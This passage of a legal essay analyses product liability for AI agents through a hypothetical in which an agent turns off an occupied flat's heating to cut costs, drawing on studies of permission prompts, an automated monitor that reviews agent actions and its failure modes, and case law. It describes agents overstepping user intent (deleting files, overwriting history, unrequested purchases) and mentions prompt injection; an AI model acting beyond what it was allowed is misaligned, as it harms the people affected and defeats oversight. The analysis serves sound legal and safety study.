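Some states may still give warnings more weight. Under comment j to the older section 402A, a product with a warning is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article for South Carolina lawyers, describes the conflict between the two comments. In a state that still follows the older comments, such as Oregon, the developer would argue that the agent was safe for anyone who left the confirmation step on.

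Where comment l applies, the better warning can count against the developer. It includes an option to keep confirmations on for heating alone, so the developer has evidently already built the safer design. The tenant's lawyer will ask why the developer left this optional and set no minimum temperature. A warning about occupied homes also won't stop a manager who, like Martinez, wrongly believes the flat is empty.

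The developer's best reply is that the alternative would create other dangers. The Texas judges agreed that a manufacturer should not be liable for rejecting a design that would be equally or more dangerous in other circumstances. For example, an agent that can never let the temperature fall below a fixed minimum might keep a leaking boiler running. That is a good reason to let the agent shut off a boiler in an emergency and alert someone at once, but not to let it shut one off to save money.

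## Do people who use agents heed warnings?

The better of the two heating warnings helps the tenant only if people like the manager read such notices and act on them. Judges have mostly had to guess whether people do, but developers of agents can measure this. In 2026 Anthropic published several sets of figures about how people use Claude Code. Like most of the evidence, they concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, so applying them to the heating example requires some caution.

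### Approving and switching off

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before changing a file or running a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves much by itself, because most prompts probably concern harmless routine commands, and someone who read every one carefully might approve nearly as many. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval. They evidently do look at some requests, although people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without noticing any danger.

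Many users also do what the manager did. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the setting that bypasses prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

Users more often let an agent act without approving each step as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible for a programmer sitting at the screen,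 who can often undo a mistake, but it offers little protection when an agent runs a building overnight. The figures also cover a single product, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier.

These counts bear mainly on foreseeability. Anthropic could hardly call a user who turns off prompts unusual. Now that the figures are public, the developer of the heating agent would need some reason for claiming that property managers behave differently from programmers.

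*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found similar results. It asked about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind without close review. People who carefully checked the code their agents wrote were not significantly less likely to do this (61%, against 67% of the rest).

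Respondents who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't show that knowledge makes anyone careless. But a developer could cite it when a plaintiff claims that hearing about earlier accidents would have made a user careful.

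For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that close supervision defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

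But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If they do, a notice about a rare and serious action is more likely to get their attention than one that appears all day. Salerno and colleagues connect their results to older research on browser security warnings, which found that repeated exposure can dull people's attention and that the way a warning is presented changes how they respond. A developer can therefore influence how many of its users pay attention, which makes it harder to treat their inattention as outside the developer's control.

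### A planted danger

Approval rates can't show how often people catch dangerous requests, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. To measure how often people catch them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being measured.

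Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's planned actions and blocks any that look destructive or outside the user's wishes. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had let through. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

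Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published this result, and the testers had no code to lose. People may guard their employer's real systems better than a vendor's dummy ones. But the testers were at work and knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss most of them.

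The experiment tested only approval prompts, not warnings in general. The testers saw a command and had to work out what it would do. Nobody told them that it could wipe out their files, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore a plain warning that cold could make someone ill.

### Plainer prompts and standing rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry and used prompts that described each of the agent's actions in plain language, which brings the experiment closer to the manager's situation. The 113 American participants supervised the agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

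One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Participants in the last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who decided everything themselves approved 40% of the excessive actions and refused the other 60%. That looks far better than the testers' 14%, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for plain wording to explain the whole gap. For example, there were only 18 prompts, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a line of code. Participants who had the model's help approved 46% of the excessive actions they saw.

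The rule-writers did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, and no one had real money or messages at stake. Still, people in all three groups said they felt in control, the rule-writers no less than the others.

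The better warning in the heating case gives the manager the same kind of choice. He might well keep confirmations on for heating, so the agent has to ask him first, and still approve a request to turn off the third-floor radiators because he had just asked for lower bills.

It may help to give people something specific to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, programmers who inspected an agent's line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. For a boiler, the equivalent would be a prompt that shows the flat, the forecast temperature and whether anyone is at home.

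### When a warning changes only opinions

An experiment with chatbots suggests that a developer would have a weaker defense than it seems if its research showed that customers saw its warning and trusted the agent less as a result. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

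The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who saw no banner. The estimates don't rule out a small effect on some of these measures, and believing flattery about a quarrel is quite different from approving an agent's action. A court would do better to ask for evidence of what users did after they saw a warning, because their opinion of the product is a poor substitute.

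Ibrahim and colleagues also question whether the familiar notice that AI can make mistakes works any better than the plain label, though they did not test that wording.

### What developers tell users

Users can't heed a warning that the developer never gave. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 for eight kinds of safety information, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. It found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

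Business platforms, which a property company would be likely to buy, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Some command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations, several browser agents asked only at risky points such as payments, and Perplexity's Comet browser worked on its own once a user had given it a task.

A plaintiff could use the Index to show that buyers often had no public source of information about a danger. The Index does not prove that a particular buyer received no warning, because suppliers give business customers documents that never appear online, and Staufer and colleagues used only public material. They invited all the companies to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. An empty entry is also not evidence that an agent is unsafe.

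The record for chatbots is longer but messier. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several companies on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, and searched the answers for a statement that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. For the questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 included no disclaimers in 2025, so differences between companies don't fully explain the fall.

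For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably the most useful thing a chatbot can tell a sick person. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a broader definition and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in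 83% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

A plaintiff could argue from the OpenAI figures that a developer once gave a warning and later stopped. That would be awkward for the developer, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the disclaimers disappeared, and more accurate models tended to include fewer of them. It is less clear that patients lost much, since the plain AI label had little effect in the chatbot experiment. Still, a plaintiff who received no warning can rely on the heeding presumption in many states, whereas a clear warning may defeat the claim even if such warnings do little to change behavior.

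### The tenant's case with numbers in it

The heating developer would cite the studies of inattentive users as evidence that the manager would have ignored a better warning too. The studies are a reasonable start, but they describe groups of people, and the manager's own log of dismissed notices would be much better evidence of what he would have done. None of the studies tested a specific warning that appears once, beside the switch, to a person who is about to turn off a safeguard, and the testers who did worst had already seen at least 50 prompts.

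One reason not to let this defence succeed too easily is that the developer decides how many prompts its users see. If it could escape liability by proving that users had stopped reading them, it would benefit from having shown too many.

The same evidence can also weaken the tenant's case. If the tenant argues that the developer should have made the confirmation step impossible to turn off, the tenant must show that this would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If managers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a prompt would have stopped the shutdown only about 14% of the time, far too rarely to meet that standard. Even under Herbosch's proposal to compensate people for a lost chance, the tenant would recover less than $14,000 for a $100,000 injury on that theory.

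But that 14% also weakens the developer's main argument, which is that the manager caused the injury by switching the step off. If he would probably have approved the shutdown anyway, switching off the step made little difference. The developer could fairly reply that anyone can understand a request to turn off the heating in an occupied flat, and that Yan's participants refused most of the excessive actions when they decided on each one in plain language. A jury might be somewhat skeptical of that reply if the developer also claims that the manager would have ignored an equally plain warning, although a person can skip a notice and still refuse a specific request.

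All this gives the tenant more reason to bring a design claim, because a minimum temperature works even if nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's experiment also supports such a claim, because it shows that at least one developer found an automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The company thought the check good enough to make it the default for most individual and team subscribers. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model did the grading.

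This is not enough to conclude that every agent should have had such a check. Anthropic tested it on software work and published the results only in August 2026, so they don't help someone injured by an agent sold the year before. The check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. In most of those cases, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

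The manager's instruction to cut energy costs can easily lead to this error, since turning off the heating does cut them. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes systems.

A developer that replaces prompts with its own check also gives up part of its defence. With prompts, it could argue that the user had approved the action or had chosen to stop looking. Once the check is the default, a dangerous action that gets through looks much more like a failure of the product.

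## Can a developer rely on the deployer's expertise instead of warning?

The developer in the heating case could also argue that the property company needed no warning, or that the company should have warned its own staff. Neither argument depends on whether people read warnings. The company's business is managing heated buildings, and it knows that a cold flat can harm a tenant. It also connected the agent to its own boilers and employs the manager who needed the warning.

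Three legal rules deal with arguments like these, and they are easy to confuse:

- Under the sophisticated-user defence, a manufacturer owes no warning to people who know the danger, or should know it, from their trade or training.
- Under the sophisticated-intermediary defence, a supplier may sometimes leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the chain, who may know nothing.
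- Under the learned-intermediary rule, a drug company generally has to warn the doctor and not the patient.

Courts have made the confusion worse. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court called the terminology "notoriously confusing" and noted that other courts had called the sophisticated-intermediary defence "learned intermediary" and "bulk supplier".

### Where the two sophistication defences come from

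Both sophistication defences grew out of section 388 of the second Restatement. That section makes a supplier liable if it knows or has reason to know that its product is likely to be dangerous in use, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to tell them. The sophisticated-user defence comes from the second condition.

The sophisticated-intermediary defence comes from comment n, which discusses whether telling the buyer counts as taking reasonable care towards the users. The Texas Supreme Court's *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004) quotes most of it. Telling the buyer is enough only if it gives "a reasonable assurance that the information will reach" the people whose safety depends on it. A supplier can trust an ordinary buyer to pass on information about a slightly dangerous product. The supplier may have to do more if it knows the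 buyer is careless, if the buyer would profit from keeping quiet, or if using the product without the information could cause grave harm. Comment n also mentions people in the vicinity of the product, which helps the tenant, who never used the agent.

The products Restatement lists three main factors: how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the seller could effectively warn users itself. In its example, which is close to the heating case, an employer buys machinery for its employees. If there is reason to doubt that the employer will pass on the warnings, the seller must warn the employees directly where that is reasonably feasible.

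### A technician who should have known

The leading case on sophisticated users is the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). Johnson repaired large air-conditioning systems. In 2002 he used high heat to join pipes on a unit that American Standard had made in 1965. Refrigerant left in the pipes can turn into phosgene, a toxic gas, when heated. Johnson said that breathing it had scarred his lungs, and he sued American Standard for not warning him.

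Johnson had taken a year-long course and passed a five-part exam for the highest federal certification in his trade. Since 1997 he had received a safety sheet with every purchase of the refrigerant. He said he had read the sheet but had not understood that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. The court ruled against him without a trial, because technicians had generally known about the danger since about 1931. Johnson's own knowledge did not matter, because a manufacturer can't find out which technicians have forgotten their training, and people who present themselves as trained imply that they have the knowledge that goes with it. The court added that warning people about things they already know teaches them to ignore warnings.

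This defence applies only if the danger is "so generally known within the trade or profession" that nobody would expect a warning. The court measured the trade's knowledge when the injury happened, not when the product was sold. That could help an agent's developer, since a danger that only specialists understood at release may be common knowledge two years later. But a new version may behave in ways that nobody outside the company has seen. Federal judges in Michigan and New Jersey have allowed the defence in negligence cases but not under strict liability.

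### A buyer that knew almost everything

In *Webb*, the buyer knew a great deal about asbestos, but the injured man did not. William Webb was a warehouseman and driver who handled cement pipe made by Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. He sued Special Electric, which had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. A jury found Special Electric liable for failure to warn. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake.

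Under its test, the supplier must prove two things:

- It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

Johns-Manville had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s and had its own research department. Webb's expert knew of no American company that understood asbestos better. But no evidence showed that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and at least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers it was safer. Nor did any evidence show that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville hadn't even warned its own workers until the mid-1970s.

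Because the reliance must be real, a developer can't invent it after an accident. A contract in which the property company agrees to train its managers on listed risks would be good evidence of reliance. A general clause about complying with the law would be much weaker evidence.

Suppliers can win under this approach. In *Persons v. Salomon North America*, an earlier California case, a maker of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings could fail with certain boots and explained how to treat the boots. The maker had no effective way to warn each skier, and the shop had its own legal duty to its customers. The court held that warning the shop was enough.

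*Webb* leaves open how the test applies to the buyer's own employees, such as the manager. *Humble Sand* comes closer to that situation. Raymond Gomez worked in Texas plants that cleaned steel pipe by blasting it with flint, and he contracted silicosis, an incurable lung disease. Humble, one of the flint suppliers, warned on its bag labels that the flint might injure health without proper protective equipment. When Gomez asked his foreman about the label, the foreman told him he would be fine if he wore his hood and mask. Gomez took the hood off during breaks, when the air was still full of dust, and did not know the dust could kill him.

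In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, the Texas Supreme Court found that employers in the industry had long known about silicosis, so Humble, the supplier, did not have to warn them. But it might still have owed a warning to their workers, most of whom did not know. Humble argued that it could rely on employers because the law required them to warn their staff. The court rejected this argument because it would mean suppliers never had to warn a customer's employees about dangers the customer should know about. However, the court also threw out a judgment of about $2 million for Gomez, a worker, and ordered a new trial because he had not shown that suppliers' warnings could generally reach workers across the industry. Justice O'Neill, joined in dissent by Justice Schneider, pointed out that the majority accepted that a better label would have cost next to nothing and would have saved Gomez.

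A tenant in Texas would therefore need evidence about building managers in general. That should be easier to get than evidence about sandblasters, because a developer can usually count how many users saw an on-screen notice.

### Doctors and advertisements

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999) lists four reasons for the learned-intermediary rule: courts don't want to come between doctor and patient, the doctor traditionally made the decision, drug companies had no good way to reach patients, and the information is complicated.

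The case was about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. The women who sued said Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning any dangers. The court held, five to two, that a drug company that markets directly to consumers can owe them a warning as well. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly claim to have no way of reaching patients. If a company follows the federal regulator's rules on warnings, its warning is presumed adequate.

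*Perez* has limited authority even for drugs. Law Journal Newsletters' *Perez v. Wyeth and Direct-to-Consumer Ads* (2005) calls the exception novel and notes that many states have codified the learned-intermediary rule. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, kept the rule for Norplant itself. Plaintiffs suing agent developers don't need an exception, because a developer normally has no doctor to rely on. The reasoning in *Perez* about communication is still useful, because a developer whose product exchanges messages with its users is even less able than Wyeth to claim that it could not reach them.

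### Products that other people finish

Agents are often assembled from several companies' products, and each company may say the danger came from another's product. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had supplied the Navy with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. They delivered much of the equipment without any asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had worked on the ships developed cancer and died. The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to warn about parts they had not made or sold.

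The court rejected that defence by six votes to three. It also rejected the rule that the veterans had won under in the court below, which would have required a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee the use of a dangerous part. That would make companies imagine every possible combination and bury users in warnings. Under the court's middle position, a manufacturer must warn if three conditions hold:

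- Its product requires the part.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The court limited its decision to maritime law but noted that the highest courts of New York and Maryland had taken a similar approach under state law.

The closest equivalent to the Navy's bare pumps is agent software that comes without a model and is useless until the customer plugs one in. If its developer knows that models of the kind it requires tend to delete files when confused, the developer would have trouble arguing that the model was someone else's product. *DeVries* gives the heating developer little help. The case would not oblige the developer to study boilers, because an agent meant for any operation doesn't require one. But the hidden danger was that the agent would turn the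 boiler off, and a developer has to warn about its own product under ordinary rules.

### Four kinds of deployer

The defences work best for a developer that sells to a large bank with an AI security team. The bank needs no general warning about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, because the team will already know about it. But if the developer's tests show that the latest version follows hidden instructions in invoices twice as often as the last one, the developer may still need to tell the bank. Most of the bank's staff know much less than the security team, so the developer has to rely on the bank as an intermediary to warn them. That is probably reasonable, because the bank trains its staff and answers to regulators, and if it runs the agent inside its own software, the developer's notices may never appear on an employee's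 screen. A developer that gave the security team its test results and got a written promise to pass on the important ones would have a strong defence.

The small property company, by contrast, understands boilers and knows who lives in the building, but it has no reason to know what the agent does when told to save energy. Property managers know that cold is dangerous to tenants, but they wouldn't necessarily know that this agent might cause it, so the sophisticated-user defence should fail. The sophisticated-intermediary defence might work if the developer had properly warned the company's director and had good reason to think that the director would tell the manager. But small companies rarely have anyone whose job is to pass on such warnings, and the developer could have put the warning on the manager's screen. If the developer's records also showed that the confirmation step was off,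 it had reason to doubt that anyone had told the manager to leave it on.

There is usually no intermediary between the developer and a consumer. Someone who lets an agent book holidays knows that software makes mistakes, but probably little else that the developer knows. The developer can reach that person directly, and has often already done so to sell the agent. If the consumer happens to be an expert, such as a security engineer using an agent at home, the developer could raise the sophisticated-user defence, but only for dangers that such engineers generally know about.

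The hardest case is when a business downloads a model and builds its own agent on it. The model's developer may not know that the business exists, let alone who its users are. The developer's position resembles that of a company that sells raw materials in bulk. In *Artiglio v. General Electric*, a California court held that such a supplier owes no duty to consumers of the finished product if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changes it, and the supplier has little to do with the final product.

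A model's developer can't count on meeting all four. A business that adds a logo and a few instructions has not substantially changed the model. Anyone can download the model, so the buyer may be a bank or a teenager, and Comment n warns against leaving information about a highly dangerous article to someone "of whose character he knows nothing". A sensible developer would publish known dangers alongside the download, where any builder will see them. The business then has a duty of its own. It develops the finished agent, knows what the agent is for, and can warn the users. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in a case about pumps and asbestos that the maker of the whole product is often better placed to warn than the maker of a part.

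### Knowing the trade and knowing the agent

In all four cases, the deployer's expertise is mostly in something other than how the agent fails. A bank knows banking, and its AI security team knows about agents in general, but perhaps only the developer has measured how often a particular version of its agent ignores a spending limit. A developer also sees failures across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own.

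*Webb* strongly supports this objection. If the best-informed asbestos company in America might not have known about one type of asbestos, a court should be slow to assume that a deployer knows about one version of an agent. *Johnson* does not rebut the objection, because the danger in that case was described in study guides and safety sheets, and technicians had known about it for decades. Most agents have nothing comparable. Staufer and colleagues found that few prominent agents even have their own system card.

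A developer that publishes its test results has a better argument, since it can say that any competent deployer should have read them. The majority in *Webb* left room for this argument by letting a supplier rely on a buyer that "should be aware" of the danger. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye disagreed. She thought that a supplier should have to warn the buyer or know that the buyer actually was aware, because warning a direct buyer is so easy. She also suggested that information technology might now let suppliers find and warn people much further down the supply chain. Her rule seems better suited to agents, because a developer that has a customer's email address has little legitimate reason to leave the customer to find the warning deep in a system card.

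Developers can fairly answer that they lack information too, because only the deployer knows which systems it has connected, what permissions it has granted and who could get hurt. *Fierro v. International Harvester*, which the California Supreme Court discussed in *Johnson*, supports them. A packaging company had bought a truck with little more than an engine, a cab and a chassis, and had added a refrigeration unit. After a fatal crash and fire, the driver's widow argued that the manufacturer should have warned the company about running power cables from the unit to the truck's battery. The *Fierro* court rejected her claim on other grounds, but remarked that such a company did not need to be told that sparks can ignite petrol.

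Relying on the deployer's expertise is a good defence when the danger comes from the deployer's own choices. If a bank gives an agent a login that can move unlimited sums, the developer shouldn't have to explain why that is risky. But the court in *Fierro* stressed that the manufacturer knew nothing about the truck that the buyer didn't know or couldn't readily see. In the heating case, the deployer knew that someone lived in the flat, and the developer knew, or could have learned by testing, that the agent turned off heating to save energy. Nobody could have predicted the injury without both facts. Only the developer could have supplied the second, and doing so would have taken one sentence. A developer that hosts its agent may also be able to see that a customer has connected a boiler, so the deployer isn't always the only one who knows its set-up.

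### Claims that survive the defence

Even if the developer proves that the property company was sophisticated, that defeats only the failure-to-warn claim. The company's expertise doesn't affect whether the agent should have had a minimum temperature. But the tenant has to show that the design was defective for some reason other than the missing warning. Johnson also brought a design claim, but it rested entirely on the missing warning, so it failed with the rest of his case. A tenant who argues that the design was defective because it "lacked adequate notices" would probably lose too.

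The defence may also be weaker where the expert's misuse was predictable. In 1982 a federal court in California thought that plaintiffs should be able to defeat the sophisticated-user defence by showing that the manufacturer could have foreseen the expert's misuse. The California Supreme Court mentioned this view in a footnote to *Johnson* but declined to rule on it. The question matters for agents because the survey by Wu and colleagues suggested that experts skip safeguards too. If a court accepted the federal court's view, a developer that knew experts were switching off the same safeguard every day could not use the bank's expertise as a defence.

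A deployer's expertise can still reduce what the developer pays after the defence has failed, because juries consider it when they divide the fault.

### The RISE Act

A bill in Congress would protect developers much more than the courts have when the users are professionals. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Lummis's examples include doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers. A property manager does not closely resemble these, so the bill would probably not affect the heating case.

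To qualify, a developer would have to do three things before releasing the product:

- publish a model card that describes its training data, testing, intended uses and limitations
- publish the model specification, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and giving written reasons for each omission
- give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses

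The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would override state law, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

Lummis argues that current rules expose developers to lawsuits even when trained, licensed people use their tools responsibly. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability In Certain Uses* (2025) quotes her statement that professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The bill would also replace differing state standards with a single federal one. Its best feature is the documentation requirement, because only the developer has measured how its product fails. The common-law defences give a developer much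 less reason to publish this information, since it can argue that the customer should have known anyway.

The main argument against the bill is that it could leave an injured client with nobody to sue. Suppose a doctor reads all the documentation, checks the AI's recommendation as carefully as any good doctor would, and still misses an error that better testing by the developer would have caught. The doctor was not negligent, and the developer is immune because it was negligent but not reckless, so the patient bears the whole loss. The sophisticated-intermediary defence would still let the patient bring a design claim, but the bill appears to bar that too.

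Professionals also may not be able to check what they are responsible for. Tschider wrote before the bill, but her objection to using human supervisors as shields against liability applies to it. Documentation helps a lawyer who wants to know whether a tool invents cases, because the lawyer can look them up, but it helps a doctor less if the error lies in a pattern across millions of scans that no person can see.

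The 30-day period is another weakness because, although it is a reasonable time to revise a long technical document, it is far too long for an email about a dangerous fault. A developer that discovers a serious failure on 1 March and tells no one could keep its immunity if a patient is hurt on 20 March, unless a court found the delay reckless. Even after the deadline, the developer would lose immunity only if its failure to update caused the harm.

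The bill has made no visible progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it there in July 2026. *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), showed no co-sponsors and no action after introduction as of April 2026. The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. Unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

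## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

If the developer can't use the property company's expertise as a complete defence, the tenant may have good claims against both companies, and a jury must divide the blame between them. The tenant has been blameless so far, but suppose they noticed the flat getting cold and had the property company's emergency number, but waited a day to ring it. The damages come to $1,000,000, and the jury assigns 25% of the fault to the developer, 65% to the property company and 10% to the tenant. Depending on the state, the developer might then owe the tenant $900,000, $250,000 or nothing.

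### From percentages to dollars

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the tenant's damages by the tenant's share of the fault, which leaves $900,000. Nearly every state uses some version of this rule. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists about ten states where a victim who was 99% at fault can still recover 1% of the damages. Most of the others bar victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%, which wouldn't affect this tenant. But in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault normally recovers nothing, so the tenant could lose the whole claim over one day's delay. Some states apply these rules only to negligence, so a strict liability claim may survive where a negligence claim fails.

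Juries can also divide responsibility for a defective product, even when nobody has to prove carelessness. The products Restatement has a section on this, and its title lists plaintiffs, sellers, distributors "and Others" (H2O, *Third Restatement § 17*).

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the $900,000, so the developer pays $250,000 and the property company pays $650,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $900,000 from either company, though not twice. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) counts 14 several-only states, 7 with pure joint and several liability, and 29 with a mixture of the two. Florida is several-only, which is why Tesla owed only its 33% of the compensatory damages in the Autopilot case.

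In many of the mixed states, a defendant owes the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the property company could owe the tenant the whole $900,000, but the developer would owe only $250,000. California instead distinguishes between kinds of damages. According to the law firm White and Williams, each defendant there owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. If $600,000 of the tenant's damages are for hospital bills and lost wages and $400,000 are for pain, the developer could owe $540,000 of the first sum (all but the tenant's 10%) and $100,000 of the second (its own 25%).

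| Rule | Most the developer could owe the tenant | Developer's final cost if the property company pays its share | Tenant's uncompensated loss if the property company has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Joint and several above a 50% threshold | $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| California's rule | $640,000 | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| Pure joint and several | $900,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

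The result in the last row is less common than it looks, because four of the seven pure joint and several states are also the four that bar any victim who shares the fault. In those states a tenant could collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer if blameless, but would usually get nothing if slightly careless. Only Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island combine pure joint and several liability with a reduced award for a tenant who was 10% to blame.

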